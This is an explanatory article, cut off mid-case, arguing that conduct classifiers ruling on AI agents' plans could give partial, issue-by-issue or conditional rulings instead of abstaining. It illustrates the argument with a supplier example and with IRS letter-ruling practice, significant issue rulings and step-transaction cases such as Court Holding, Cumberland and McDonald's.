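# Partial, issue-by-issue and conditional rulings instead of declining to rule

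## What a conduct classifier can answer when it cannot decide the whole case

A conduct classifier is a model or service that labels a described action by an AI agent as permitted or forbidden under a given body of rules. The agent submits its plan before acting and receives a ruling. If the classifier can settle only part of what the plan raises, it can decline to rule, or it can give a narrower ruling that covers only some of the questions or holds only if certain facts are true. Tax authorities have long faced the same choice when taxpayers ask about a transaction in advance.

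In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Hadfield (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that takes fairly general instructions, works out a plan and acts on it with tools, for instance by sending an email or executing a contract. An agent that buys goods for a large retailer makes many decisions without anyone watching each one. Some raise legal questions, and others raise questions of custom that no statute answers.

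### Classification institutions and the query interface

The case for letting agents put these questions to an outside body is based on an older theory of law. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, ask how a community can keep legal order without a central authority to enforce it. Their account depends on a classification institution, a person or organisation that attaches shared labels to conduct, such as lawful or unlawful, so that ordinary members of the community know what to punish. They took the term from machine learning, where a classifier sorts data into categories, as a spam filter sorts e-mail.

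Their model has two buyers and a seller. The seller can sometimes save money by performing a contract badly, and a buyer's only sanction is to skip the next purchase. Each buyer also has private views about what counts as a breach. An earlier version of the model, which Hadfield and Weingast (2011) set out in *What is Law?*, assumes that one buyer's boycott is too weak to deter the seller and that two together are strong enough:

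δP/(1 + δ) < c < 2δP/(1 + 2δ)

Suppose the price P is 100, the cost c that the seller avoids by performing badly is 55, and the weight δ that the seller puts on next period's profit is 0.9. Cheating one buyer saves the seller 55. Losing one sale in the next period costs 0.9 × (100 − 55), or 40.5, so the seller cheats. Losing both sales costs 81, so the seller performs. The buyers therefore have to act together, which requires a common label for what the seller did.

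Doubt about the label weakens the arrangement. A buyer considering a boycott must predict how the institution would classify the seller's conduct, and trust that the other buyer and the seller predict the same thing. Hadfield and Weingast therefore hold that the institution needs a recognised way of resolving ambiguity, such as a court or the Law Speaker of medieval Iceland. The formal model has only two labels, wrongful and not wrongful, and none for a case that the institution can settle in part.

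In 2011, Hadfield and Weingast considered whether people could simply ask the institution how it would classify an act, and were doubtful. Queries would be costly, they would force people to disclose private information, and a single body could not answer everyone in a large market. Software weakens the objections about cost and scale, but does little about disclosure, since an agent that asks about a plan has to describe it.

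*Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, revives the idea for AI agents by proposing "Model Specification Institutions", in which citizen assemblies, expert panels or digital juries would write and update a document of norms. These institutions would also provide or support interfaces that give an agent a classification when it needs to act. A hard question could go to a human jury, or to a system that predicts the jury's answer and is regularly updated with real jury decisions. A state-run institution could let agents look up whether a valid court order exists. A conduct classifier would answer such queries.

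The agent must also work out whose classifications count. In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) tested this with a fruit-harvesting game where institutions announced which harvesting behaviour was acceptable. Language-model agents with a module built for this task identified the institution the group obeyed faster than agents without it, and were better at ignoring an institution the group did not follow.

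### The supplier case

One scenario in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay concerns a retailer whose long-standing supplier is accused of not paying taxes. In an invented variant, a retailer's purchasing agent reads press reports that a supplier owes taxes. The agent asks a conduct classifier whether it may stop ordering from the supplier and withhold payment on the last invoice. The overall verdict, which covers the whole plan, depends on three issues, each a question of rule or fact that the classifier must answer to reach that verdict.

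1. Does the contract allow the retailer to stop ordering? Yes, because it sets no minimum.
2. Is a press accusation an acceptable ground for dropping a supplier? The community's norm is unsettled. Some members think that nobody should trade with a tax evader, and others think that only a court's finding should count.
3. May the retailer withhold the invoice? Only if the tax authority has ordered it to hold the money. The agent's request does not mention whether such an order exists.

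The rules permit the plan only if all three answers favour it. The classifier has one favourable answer, one open norm and one missing fact, so it cannot reach an overall verdict.

### Outright abstention, coverage and error rate

When a machine learning system cannot decide a case, the standard response is outright abstention, which means giving no verdict on any part of the request. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, defines it as the refusal to answer a query. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rule for trading off errors against rejected cases. In practice, a system estimates how likely it is to be right and withholds its answer when that estimate falls below a threshold.

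The threshold for answering follows from the penalty for a mistake. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) includes a prompt with the instruction to answer only if more than 75% confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses 3 and "I don't know" scores 0. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 points on average, which is above zero exactly when p exceeds 0.75. For any threshold t, the matching penalty is t/(1 − t), so a classifier should require 99% confidence when a mistake is 99 times as bad as a correct answer is good.

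For a system that sometimes abstains, coverage is the share of requests it answers, and the error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. If a classifier receives 1,000 requests, answers 800 and gets 40 of those wrong, its coverage is 80% and its error rate is 5%. If it also withholds its 200 least certain answers, and 30 of the 40 wrong answers are among them, coverage falls to 60% and the error rate to about 1.7%. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes this as the fundamental trade-off, in which a more selective system can make fewer errors but answers fewer queries.

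When both numbers count whole requests, the supplier case counts as unanswered, even though the classifier could have settled the first issue and stated the rule on the third. Plans with many issues are the most likely to count as unanswered. If a classifier has a 90% chance of settling each issue, and the issues are independent, it can settle every issue in about 73% of plans with three issues but only 35% of plans with ten.

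If the classifier simply refuses to rule, the purchasing agent does not learn that the contract is no obstacle, or that the answer on the invoice depends on a single fact, which the retailer's own records may well contain. It also does not learn that the remaining doubt concerns a community norm, so it may send the contract to a lawyer who has nothing to add. Meanwhile the invoice falls due, and the agent has to risk a mistake that the classifier avoided by abstaining. If it withholds payment and no order exists, it breaks the rules, and if it pays despite an order, it defies the tax authority.

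### Three kinds of narrower ruling

Tax authorities have alternatives to declining a whole case. An advance tax ruling is a tax authority's written statement of how the law applies to a transaction the taxpayer has described, usually before the transaction takes place. The authority generally takes the facts as the taxpayer states them and leaves any checking to a later audit. A no-rule list sets out the questions, called no-rule issues, on which the authority will not rule or will not ordinarily rule. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) publishes such a list every year. When a transaction raises both a no-rule issue and ordinary ones, the IRS has rules for when it will answer the ordinary ones alone.

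A conduct classifier could narrow its answers in three ways. A partial ruling settles some issues and states expressly that it gives no opinion on the rest. An issue-by-issue ruling gives a separate verdict, or a separate refusal, for each issue. A conditional ruling is a verdict that holds only if stated assumptions are true. In the supplier case the answers would look like this:

| Answer | What the purchasing agent receives |
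|---|---|
| Outright abstention | No verdict. |
| Partial ruling | The contract allows the retailer to stop ordering. No opinion on any other part of the plan. |
| Issue-by-issue ruling | Contract: stopping is permitted. Press accusation as a ground: no verdict, because the norm is unsettled. Invoice: no verdict without knowing whether an order exists. |
| Conditional ruling | If the tax authority has ordered the retailer to hold the money, the retailer may withhold the invoice. |

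The partial ruling groups together everything it leaves undecided, whereas the issue-by-issue ruling shows the agent which issues are undecided. The forms can also be combined, and the most useful reply here would be an issue-by-issue ruling with the condition written into its third entry.

A classifier that attaches several yes-or-no labels to the same item, and may abstain on any of them, is a close machine-learning counterpart to the issue-by-issue ruling. Nguyen and Hüllermeier studied such classifiers in *Reliable Multilabel Classification* (2019). Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and c for an abstention. If p is the probability that the right label is yes, the best guess is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), and the classifier should answer only when that probability is at most c.

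In the supplier's case, with c set at 0.1, the classifier answers on the contract because it is 98% sure, which makes the risk 0.02. It puts the chance that the community accepts a press accusation at 55%, so the risk is 0.45 and it abstains. It estimates a 20% chance that the tax authority has issued an order, so answering "no" on the invoice would carry a risk of 0.2, and it abstains again. It abstains on the press accusation because the rule itself is in doubt, but on the invoice the rule is clear and a fact is missing. A conditional ruling could state that rule, but a yes, a no or a blank can't. Nguyen and Hüllermeier's method also adds up mistakes label by label, although a single issue can make a plan fail.

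### Hedges, weak verdicts and questions back

A partial ruling gives a firm answer on the issues it covers and no guess about the others. A hedged answer leaves the whole question in doubt. "Dropping the supplier is probably fine, though there may be contractual or reputational concerns" gives the agent nothing firm to rely on, even about the contract. The survey by Wen and colleagues uses the term "partial abstention" for replies that mix answering with abstaining, including self-contradictory ones in which a model declines to answer and then guesses at the answer.

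A low-confidence answer gives a verdict on the whole question with a weak probability attached. "Permitted, 60% likely" combines a near-certain point about the contract and an open question about community norms in one figure, and the agent cannot tell from it which part is uncertain.

A clarifying question is the response most easily confused with a conditional ruling. If the classifier asks, "Has the tax authority ordered the retailer to hold the money?", it gives no verdict until the agent replies. In a conditional ruling, it names the same fact and states the result that follows from it. The agent can then look for the order itself, the next day if necessary, without submitting a second request.

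Research on abstention in language models is inconsistent about where answering ends and abstaining begins. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a benchmark for robots that answer questions about their surroundings, counts "Most likely red" as an answer. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which tests models on the physics of short videos, also counts a reply as an answer if it admits doubt but still picks a direction. But the grading prompt in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists "making assumptions" as a form of abstention. A grader that follows this prompt could record a sound conditional ruling as a refusal, and the model that gave the ruling would appear to have lower coverage than one that guessed.

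## How the US tax authority rules on part of a transaction

A company planning a merger or a spin-off can ask the IRS for an advance tax ruling, called a letter ruling. The IRS sets out its rules for these requests in revenue procedures ("Rev. Proc.") and reissues the main ones every year. The IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2025) includes both Rev. Proc. 2026-1, which explains how to request a ruling, and Rev. Proc. 2026-3, which is the no-rule list.

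### Integrated transactions and no-rule issues

The IRS ordinarily will not rule on only part of an integrated transaction (a set of steps in one plan). A taxpayer who wants an exception must show "unique and compelling reasons". The policy likely exists partly because courts can treat linked steps as a single step for tax purposes (the step transaction doctrine), so a ruling on one step may be of little use alone.

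The policy is looser when only part of a transaction falls in a no-rule area, and the IRS may rule on the other parts. Many no-rule areas depend on facts, such as whether an employee's pay is reasonable, whether a transfer is a gift or whether a house is the taxpayer's main home. The list of no-rule areas is not exhaustive, and the IRS may also decline a request because it lacks the resources to answer it. It then commits to treating other taxpayers with the same question consistently and to considering whether to add the question to the list.

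An entry on the list often excludes a broad question but leaves a narrower one open. For example, the IRS will not decide whether a spin-off has a corporate business purpose, but it will rule on a legal point about the business purpose requirement if the point is not inherently factual. It also will not decide whether a charity would lose its tax exemption because of new activities, but it will rule on whether those activities further an exempt purpose.

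If the tax result of a transaction depends on the no-rule issue, the taxpayer must state in its request, to the best of its knowledge and belief, the tax consequences of that issue. If the IRS rules, it states in the letter that it did not consider the no-rule issue and expresses no opinion on it. The IRS may also decline to rule on the transaction, despite the taxpayer's statement, because the no-rule issue matters too much to the result. Rev. Proc. 2026-3 limits this refusal to "appropriate cases" but has no test for when the issue matters too much.

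The IRS accepts such a statement, called a representation, without checking it. Most representations concern facts, but this one concerns a legal result. Similarly, under the list's entry on business expenses, the IRS will not decide whether a taxpayer is engaged in a trade or business, but it will accept the taxpayer's representation that it is and rule on what follows from it. The taxpayer has to commit to one answer because the IRS does not rule on alternative plans or hypothetical situations.

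A conduct classifier could handle the supplier case from the previous section the same way, treating the unsettled norm about press accusations as a no-rule issue. The purchasing agent would state its own view of the norm, and the classifier would rule on the rest of the plan and note that it had not considered the norm. Alternatively, the classifier might decline to rule at all, because the accusation is the agent's only reason for dropping the supplier.

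### The significant issue program

On 5 May 2026 the IRS opened a wider exception for corporate transactions. Under the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2026-21* (2026), a company may ask for a ruling on one or more "significant issues" and leave the rest of the transaction out of the request. The result is a partial ruling. The program covers transactions under five sections of the tax code:

- Section 332: a parent company liquidates a subsidiary and takes over its assets.
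- Section 351: investors transfer property to a corporation they control in exchange for its stock.
- Section 355: a company distributes the stock of a subsidiary to its own shareholders, as in a spin-off.
- Section 368: companies merge, recapitalise or otherwise reorganise.
- Section 1036: shareholders swap stock for similar stock in the same corporation.

If a transaction meets the conditions of these sections, the parties generally owe no tax on their gains at the time, which tax lawyers call nonrecognition. The program also covers related questions, such as the basis of the new stock, which is the figure used to calculate the owner's taxable gain later. If an exchange clearly satisfies section 351 but raises a hard question about basis under section 358, the IRS can rule on section 358 alone. Every issue in the request must fall solely under the Associate Chief Counsel (Corporate), the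 IRS legal office for corporate tax.

A significant issue must be an issue of law that is both germane and specific. An issue is germane if the IRS must resolve it to determine some element of the transaction's tax treatment. The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2013-32* (2013), which describes an earlier version of the program, gives an example of an issue that is not germane. A wholly owned subsidiary merges into its parent, and the parent is unsure whether the merger qualifies under section 368. The IRS may decline to rule on that question if the merger clearly qualifies under section 332 and the tax result would clearly be the same under both sections.

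An issue is specific if it is the relevant question put as narrowly as possible. A company that is unsure how to count shares for an ownership test must therefore ask how to count them, not whether the whole transaction is tax-free. A change in circumstances after a transaction does not ordinarily raise a significant issue.

The answer must also be in real doubt. The program excludes comfort rulings, which are rulings on issues that a statute, a regulation, a court decision or published IRS guidance already addresses clearly and adequately. It also excludes issues whose answer is "essentially free from doubt" for any other reason. Outside the five sections, the IRS ordinarily refuses comfort rulings too, but it may add one when it is already ruling on another issue in the same transaction. The contract question in the supplier case would fail the requirement of real doubt, since the contract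 sets no minimum order. Refusing such questions saves work for a human office with a backlog, but a purchasing agent that has misread the contract would still benefit from the answer.

The IRS states in every significant issue ruling that it expresses no opinion on the overall tax consequences of the transaction, or on any issue or step that the letter does not specifically address. Earlier procedures gave more exact instructions for wording and placing this disclaimer. The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2009-25* (2009) put it at the beginning of the letter, so that readers saw the limit before the favourable answer. In 2013 the IRS added that it gave no opinion on whether the transaction qualified under the relevant section. A hurried reader would be most likely to conclude that it did. A classifier's partial ruling could also begin with its limits and name the main question it leaves open, with almost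 no extra effort.

The IRS reserves the right to rule on any issue related to the transaction that the company did not ask about, including adversely, if it thinks this serves sound tax administration. This right was already part of the 2009 program. Without it, a company could get a favourable ruling on a small point while the IRS stayed silent about a larger defect revealed by the description of the deal. The general rules in the IRS's annual procedure reduce the risk to the company, because they require the IRS to tell the taxpayer before ruling adversely and offer a chance to withdraw the request.

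### A ruling on section 355(e)

Such a ruling leaves the overall result open, as a hypothetical spin-off shows. Parent plans to distribute the stock of its subsidiary, Sub, to Parent's shareholders. Sub will then merge with an outside company, Partner, and survive the merger.

According to the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2017-52* (2017), section 355 allows a spin-off without taxable gain to the parent or income to the shareholders if it meets certain requirements. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's note *IRS Expands Scope Private Letter Ruling Program Spin-Offs* lists three. The spin-off must not be a "device" used mainly to pay out the company's earnings, must have a corporate business purpose, and must not be part of a plan under which one or more persons acquire 50% or more of either company. If a spin-off breaks only the 50% rule, which is in section 355(e), the parent pays tax on its gain but the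 shareholders do not.

Suppose Sub's stock is worth $10 billion and Parent's basis in it is $2 billion. If section 355(e) applies, Parent has a gain of $8 billion and owes $1.68 billion at the 21% federal corporate rate.

After the merger, Parent's shareholders will own 48% of Sub through the shares they already held, and Partner's shareholders will own 52%. On a simple count, Partner's shareholders have acquired more than half. But one investment fund holds stock in both Parent and Partner. It owned 12% of Parent, and therefore 12% of Sub just after the spin-off. After the merger it keeps 5.76% through its Parent shares (12% of 48%) and receives another 6% through its Partner shares, for a total of 11.76%, so its share of Sub has not grown. If Parent may exclude the fund's 6%, the acquisition is 46% and the tax does not apply.

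Companies do ask the IRS questions of this kind. Howard (2019), in *Considerations in Seeking Private Letter Rulings for Spinoffs*, cites a ruling on which counting conventions a company may use for the 50% test. He expects spin-offs combined with mergers to need rulings, because the proper methods and permissible assumptions are often uncertain. Under the 2009 program, the IRS would rule on such a question only if an adverse answer would result in a planned acquisition of 50% or more. Parent's question meets this condition because an adverse answer would put the acquisition at 52%. If the two counts had been 40% and 34%, the IRS would have refused to rule, since neither reaches 50%.

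Under the 2026 program, Parent's request must contain seven items:

| Required item | What Parent supplies |
|---|---|
| A narrative of the transaction that puts the issue in context | The spin-off, the merger and the resulting shareholdings |
| A statement of the issue | Whether the fund's 6% counts towards the 50% limit |
| An analysis of the closest legal authorities, why they do not resolve the issue and why it is significant | The rules on acquisitions, the gap in them, and the difference between 46% and 52% |
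| Information and representations from other IRS procedures, where they bear on the issue | Facts about the fund's holdings before and after the merger |
| For a ruling on part of a transaction, a representation about the tax consequences of the whole, assuming a favourable ruling | That the spin-off and merger will be tax-free if the 6% does not count |
| The precise ruling requested | That Parent may leave the 6% out of the count |
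| A statement that the request seeks no ruling outside the corporate office's jurisdiction | One sentence to that effect |

Parent must also represent, to the best of its knowledge and belief, that the spin-off otherwise satisfies section 355. Before preparing all this, Parent should discuss with the IRS whether the office will consider the question.

If the IRS agrees with Parent, the letter protects Parent from a $1.68 billion tax bill under section 355(e), provided that Parent has described the facts correctly. The letter does not establish that the spin-off is tax-free. If an auditor later finds that the spin-off had no business purpose, section 355 does not apply. Parent then owes tax on the same $8 billion gain, and its shareholders may owe tax on the stock they received.

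Parent could not have closed this gap by requesting a ruling on the whole transaction, because business purpose is a no-rule issue. In *Private Letter Ruling 201409003* (2014), the IRS approved a spin-off based on the taxpayer's representations but expressly did not rule on business purpose, device or certain section 355(e) issues. The IRS gave a narrower ruling in *Private Letter Ruling 201624011* (2016), where it approved eight separate issues in a corporate separation without ruling on whether the restructuring qualified overall. Howard reports that even when the IRS rules on a whole transaction, opinions from the company's own tax advisers typically fill the gaps.

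### Changes of policy from 2001 to 2026

The IRS has changed its policy on partial rulings five times since 2001, and it describes this history in its 2026 procedure. In 2001, a company planning a liquidation, an incorporation or most kinds of reorganisation could not get a ruling on whether the deal qualified unless the deal raised a significant issue. If it did, the IRS ruled on the entire transaction. The practice for spin-offs was different, and the IRS normally ruled on the whole transaction until 2013.

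In 2009, the IRS began a pilot program to rule on single issues in spin-offs. It said it wanted to use its resources more efficiently and make more rulings available. It also promised to try to answer within ten weeks if the company asked for a faster ruling and met certain conditions, such as supplying any further information within ten days. Wood LLP's *Easier 355 Rulings* (2009) counted the pilot among the agency's better recent ideas, but noted that it was unusual to get a ruling on "mere parts of a transaction".

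In 2013, however, the IRS twice narrowed what it would rule on. In January it added three categories of spin-off questions to its no-rule list. Wood (2013), in *New IRS Policies and the Future of Tax-Free Spin-Off and Split-Off Transactions*, objected that this abandoned sensible guidelines. He argued that companies typically needed rulings on spin-offs because courts and the IRS had left unanswered many questions that could lead to large tax bills. In June the IRS stopped ruling on whether transactions under any of the five sections qualified, and ruled only on significant issues, with the stated aim of conserving resources. A law firm's note, JD Supra's *Legal Alert* (2013), warned companies that they had until 23 August to request a letter confirming that no party would recognise a gain or loss. According to Howard, companies became more willing in the following years to go ahead on their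 advisers' opinions alone.

In 2017 the IRS resumed ruling on whole spin-off transactions and continued to offer single-issue rulings. It explained only that it had reviewed the program and decided to expand it. A company with several spin-offs in one plan could request a full ruling on one, a single-issue ruling on another and no ruling on a third. The IRS advised companies to consider how much to ask for, because requesting full rulings on routine internal spin-offs might delay the whole letter.

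In 2024 the IRS extended whole-transaction rulings to the other four sections and ended significant issue rulings for all five. Skadden's *IRS Expands Scope of Private Letter Ruling Program* (2024) described the new letters as comprehensive, unlike the earlier answers to specific technical questions. RSM's *IRS expands scope letter ruling program include many corporate transactions* (2024) welcomed them as a near-guarantee of the tax result that could also reduce the cost of tax insurance. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Cuts to Transactional No-Rule List Won't Upend Tax Advice* (2024) noted that companies had instead been relying on "should" opinions, in which an adviser expresses strong confidence but not certainty.

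The restriction to whole-transaction rulings lasted a little over two years. Taxpayers and their advisers complained to the IRS that rulings took too long and had to cover too much, and asked it to bring back significant issue rulings. The IRS did so in May 2026 and kept whole-transaction rulings as an alternative. It again cited efficient use of resources, and said the change would help it issue more rulings, faster. Skinner and McElroy (2026), in *IRS Reinstates ‘Significant Issue’ Letter Rulings for § 355 Spin‑Offs and Reorganizations*, note that the IRS had withdrawn proposed regulations on spin-offs in September 2025. With fewer general rules expected, individual rulings may matter more.

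| Year | Ruling on the whole transaction | Ruling on a single issue | Reason the IRS gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Spin-offs; most others only with a significant issue | Ordinarily no | None in its later history |
| 2009 | As in 2001 | Spin-offs | Efficiency, more rulings |
| 2013 | No | All five sections | Saving resources |
| 2017 | Spin-offs | All five sections | A review favoured expansion |
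| 2024 | All five sections | Only where another part is a no-rule issue | None in its later history |
| 2026 | All five sections | All five sections | Efficiency, more and faster rulings |

Whenever the IRS gave resources as its reason for a change, it moved towards single-issue rulings, which suggests that they are less work for its lawyers. But it took on broader rulings again in 2017 and 2024. Advisers welcomed the return of full rulings in 2024 and of narrow ones in 2026, so they seem to want a choice between the two.

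### Cost, delay and usefulness

The IRS's published figures are too broad to show how much time a narrower request saves. In 2009 the IRS estimated that 5,695 applicants spent a total of 513,150 hours a year preparing letter ruling requests, or about 90 hours each, with a range from 1 to 200. The estimate covers every area of tax under the main procedure and does not separate requests about one issue from requests about whole transactions. When the IRS revived the program in 2026, it left its existing estimate of the paperwork burden unchanged and did not estimate the time saved.

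Besides the ten-week target of the 2009 pilot, Bloomberg Tax mentions a fast-track process with a 12-week target. The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2023-26* (2023) opened this process to requests that fall solely or primarily under the corporate office. A company can request fast-track treatment for a ruling on one issue or on the whole transaction, so any time saved by a narrower request has to come from the smaller amount of work. The targets do not show how long the office actually took.

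Howard comes closest to counting which kind of ruling companies chose when both were available. By May 2019, some 20 months after the 2017 pilot began, the IRS had released roughly a dozen whole-transaction rulings on spin-offs, and these appeared to outnumber the single-issue ones. This is weak evidence that companies preferred whole-transaction rulings. Howard did not know how many requests the IRS had received, and many were probably still pending or unreleased. Companies can also withdraw a request before an adverse ruling, so the published letters are disproportionately favourable. A company with no doubtful issue might not have sought a ruling at all.

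Advisers are more specific about when narrow rulings help. EY's *Revenue Procedure revives significant issue rulings for certain corporate transactions* (2026) describes a company that knows the facts bearing on one issue but may not be able to get a ruling on the whole transaction because other parts are still changing. EY also expects the program to suit companies in a hurry and those with a question that no adviser can give an opinion on because guidance is lacking. Proskauer's *Back in Business* (2026) adds that a ruling on one uncertain point can support an adviser's opinion on the whole transaction, without the cost and delay of a full request. Both firms were writing about a new program. Proskauer cautions that the IRS has a backlog and too few staff, and that nobody yet knows how many requests it will accept or how fast it will answer.

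The histories and law firm notes cover requests only up to the ruling letter, so they do not show how often a company won a single-issue ruling and later lost in an audit on a question the letter had left open. Without that rate, the IRS record is not enough to tell whether partial rulings make taxpayers safer or mainly more confident.

The resource argument for ruling narrowly would also be weaker for a conduct classifier. The IRS has limited lawyer time, so it has reason to exclude easy questions and to require companies to explain why each issue is significant. A language model can examine another issue with little extra compute. EY's example of the unfinished deal is more applicable, because an agent often has to commit to the first step of a plan before the facts that govern the last step are available, and a ruling on the settled part can arrive before that commitment.

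## Which issues can be ruled on separately

A ruling on part of a plan helps an agent only if the rest of the plan cannot undo it. An issue is separable if its verdict does not change with the answers to the issues left open. To test an issue, the classifier works out its verdict under every possible combination of answers to the open issues. If the verdict never changes, the classifier can rule on that issue alone. With k open yes-or-no issues there are 2^k combinations, so three open issues require eight checks and ten require 1,024.

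The contract question in the supplier case can be ruled on separately. The contract sets no minimum order, whatever the community thinks of press accusations and whether or not the tax authority has ordered the retailer to hold the invoice money. The question about the press accusation is harder to classify. If the question is whether a press report alone is an acceptable ground for dropping a supplier, the tax authority's order doesn't affect the answer. If the question is whether the retailer has an acceptable ground, the answer may depend on that order, since an official order is better evidence than a newspaper report. Whether an issue can be ruled on separately therefore depends partly on its wording, which is one reason to word issues narrowly, as the IRS does when it requires a significant issue to be "specific".

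Two issues can be separable and still be statistically related. A supplier that neglects its taxes may be more likely to neglect its deliveries too, so evidence about one changes the probability of the other. The contract still means the same thing whether or not the supplier pays its taxes. Because the issues are separable, a verdict on either can stand alone, but the classifier needs to account for the statistical relationship when it combines its probabilities into a figure for the whole plan.

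### Combining verdicts when some are unknown

Three-valued logic adds the value "unknown" to yes and no. Suppose the rules permit a plan only when every issue comes out "permitted". For two issues, the overall verdict is then:

| First issue | Second issue | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Permitted | Unknown | Unknown |
| Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
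| Unknown | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The logician Stephen Kleene gave these rules for the word "and", and they extend to any number of issues. If any issue is "forbidden", the overall verdict is "forbidden", even if other issues are unknown. If at least one issue is unknown and the rest are "permitted", the overall verdict is unknown. If either of two grounds would be enough, as when late deliveries would also justify dropping the supplier, the pattern reverses and one "permitted" makes the overall verdict "permitted".

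The supplier case has one permission and two unknowns, so the plan is unknown. If the agent finds no order in the retailer's records, the third issue and the plan both become "forbidden", and nobody needs to resolve the community norm. This affects which issue to investigate first. The classifier's earlier estimate was a 20% chance that an order exists, so checking the records has an 80% chance of settling the plan. Asking a jury about the norm has only a 45% chance, and probably costs more.

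A "forbidden" ruling reached this way applies to the plan as submitted. If the agent pays the invoice and only stops ordering, the third issue no longer arises and the ruling depends on the first two. An agent told only "forbidden" would not know that this change was worth making.

The table can also miss an answer because it treats every unknown as unrelated to the others. Suppose the agent plans to withhold the invoice, which is allowed only if an order exists, and to return a deposit to the supplier, which is allowed only if no order exists. Both issues are unknown, so the table gives "unknown" for the plan. But the plan is forbidden, because the two steps can't both be allowed. To find this, the classifier has to work out the overall verdict twice, first assuming that an order exists and then assuming that none does. When a plan requires every issue to be "permitted", the table's firm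 verdicts are reliable, but some of the plans it marks "unknown" have a definite answer.

### Steps that cause a tax only together

Some plans break the rules even though each step, taken alone, is harmless. A table that combines verdicts on single steps will not detect such a plan. In tax law, courts can address this with the step transaction doctrine, which lets them treat linked steps as a single transaction.

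The clearest example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Commissioner of Internal Revenue v. Court Holding Co.* (1945). Minnie Miller and her husband owned a company whose only property was an apartment building. At the time, a company owed tax on its gain if it sold a building, but not if it handed the building to its shareholders in a liquidation. From October 1939 the company negotiated a sale with the building's lessees and two of their relatives, and the parties agreed on terms orally. When they met on 22 February 1940 to write the contract, the company's lawyer said the sale could not go ahead because the company would owe a large income tax.

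The next day the company declared a liquidating dividend and deeded the building to the Millers, who then contracted to sell it to the lessees' sister on substantially the same terms. The $1,000 the lessees had already paid the company went towards the price, and the sister received the building three days later. The Tax Court found that the company had never abandoned its sale and that the Millers' part in it was a formality. An appeals court disagreed, but the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the Tax Court's finding and held the company liable for tax on the gain.

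The company owed the tax, but a classifier that considered each step separately would have found no tax on the company at either step. Under the ordinary rules, a distribution in liquidation did not produce a taxable gain, and the company was not the seller in the Millers' contract.

Five years later, nearly the same steps led to the opposite result in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Cumberland Public Service Co.* (1950). A small Kentucky power company could not compete with a cooperative that distributed cheaper electricity. The company refused the cooperative's offer to buy its equipment because of the tax. Its shareholders then offered to acquire the equipment and sell it to the cooperative. The company distributed the equipment to them, sold its other assets and dissolved, and the shareholders completed the sale. The government collected $17,000 from the company on the theory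 that the company had really made the sale.

The trial court found that the shareholders had openly chosen this route to reduce taxes. It also found that the liquidation was genuine and that the company had never planned to sell the equipment itself. The U.S. Supreme Court let the finding stand and held that a company may liquidate without owing the corporate tax, even if avoiding that tax is a primary motive.

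In simplified form, the two cases show how the tax on a liquidation depended on two other questions:

| Did the company arrange the sale? | Do the shareholders sell after the liquidation? | Does the company owe tax on the gain? |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| No | Yes | No, as in *Cumberland* |
| Yes | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes, as in *Court Holding* |

If a classifier starts from the first row and changes one answer at a time, neither question will appear to affect the liquidation. The verdict changes only when both answers are yes, so the test for separability has to cover combinations of answers. The table simplifies the law, because both decisions deferred to what a trial court had found about the transaction as a whole. Congress later enacted section 337 of the tax code in response to the distinction, and since 1986 a company has generally owed tax on a liquidating distribution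 as well.

A classifier can handle such cases by adding a separate issue, whether the steps together amount to a sale by the company. The plan is then free of the tax only if each step and the combination are all free of it, and the three-valued table works again. If the classifier cannot settle the joint issue, it can rule on the distribution and say expressly that it gives no opinion on whether the distribution is part of a sale.

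However, it cannot do this for every combination of steps. A plan with ten steps has 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more, so the body of rules has to specify which steps belong together.

### How courts decide which steps to link

US courts use three tests to decide whether steps are linked. Under the binding commitment test, a court links an earlier step to a later one if someone was already obliged to take the later step. Under the interdependence test, as Tax Notes describes it, a court considers whether the legal relations created by one step would have been fruitless without the others. Under the end result test, it considers whether the steps were parts of a single transaction the parties intended from the start.

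The choice of test can decide the case. In the Seventh Circuit's *McDonald's Restaurants of Illinois, Inc. v. C. I. R* (1982), McDonald's wanted to acquire a group of franchised restaurants for stock, but the owners wanted cash. They agreed on a merger that paid the owners in McDonald's shares. It closed on 1 April 1973, and the owners sold nearly all the shares in October. If the merger and the sale were separate, the merger was a tax-free reorganisation, and McDonald's had to calculate its deductions from the restaurants' old, lower basis. If they were one transaction, McDonald's had bought the restaurants and could use its cost of about $29 million.

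The Tax Court accepted that the owners had firmly intended to sell, but judged the steps separately because no contract obliged them to sell. The Seventh Circuit judged the steps together and ruled for McDonald's subsidiaries, which had faced $566,403 in additional tax. Later regulations effectively overruled the law on shareholders' continuing interest that the case had applied, but the case still clearly shows how two courts can agree on the facts and disagree about whether one step can be judged without the other.

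Linking the steps can help the taxpayer, as it did in the McDonald's case and in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Commissioner of Internal Revenue v. Clark et ux* (1989). Donald Clark was the sole shareholder of a surveying company that merged into a subsidiary of a much larger company, NL Industries. He could have had 425,000 NL shares, but chose 300,000 shares and $3.25 million in cash. The IRS treated the cash as if his own company had paid it to him before the merger. That would make it a dividend, taxable as ordinary income up to the company's accumulated profits of $2,319,611, and Clark would owe another $972,504.74.

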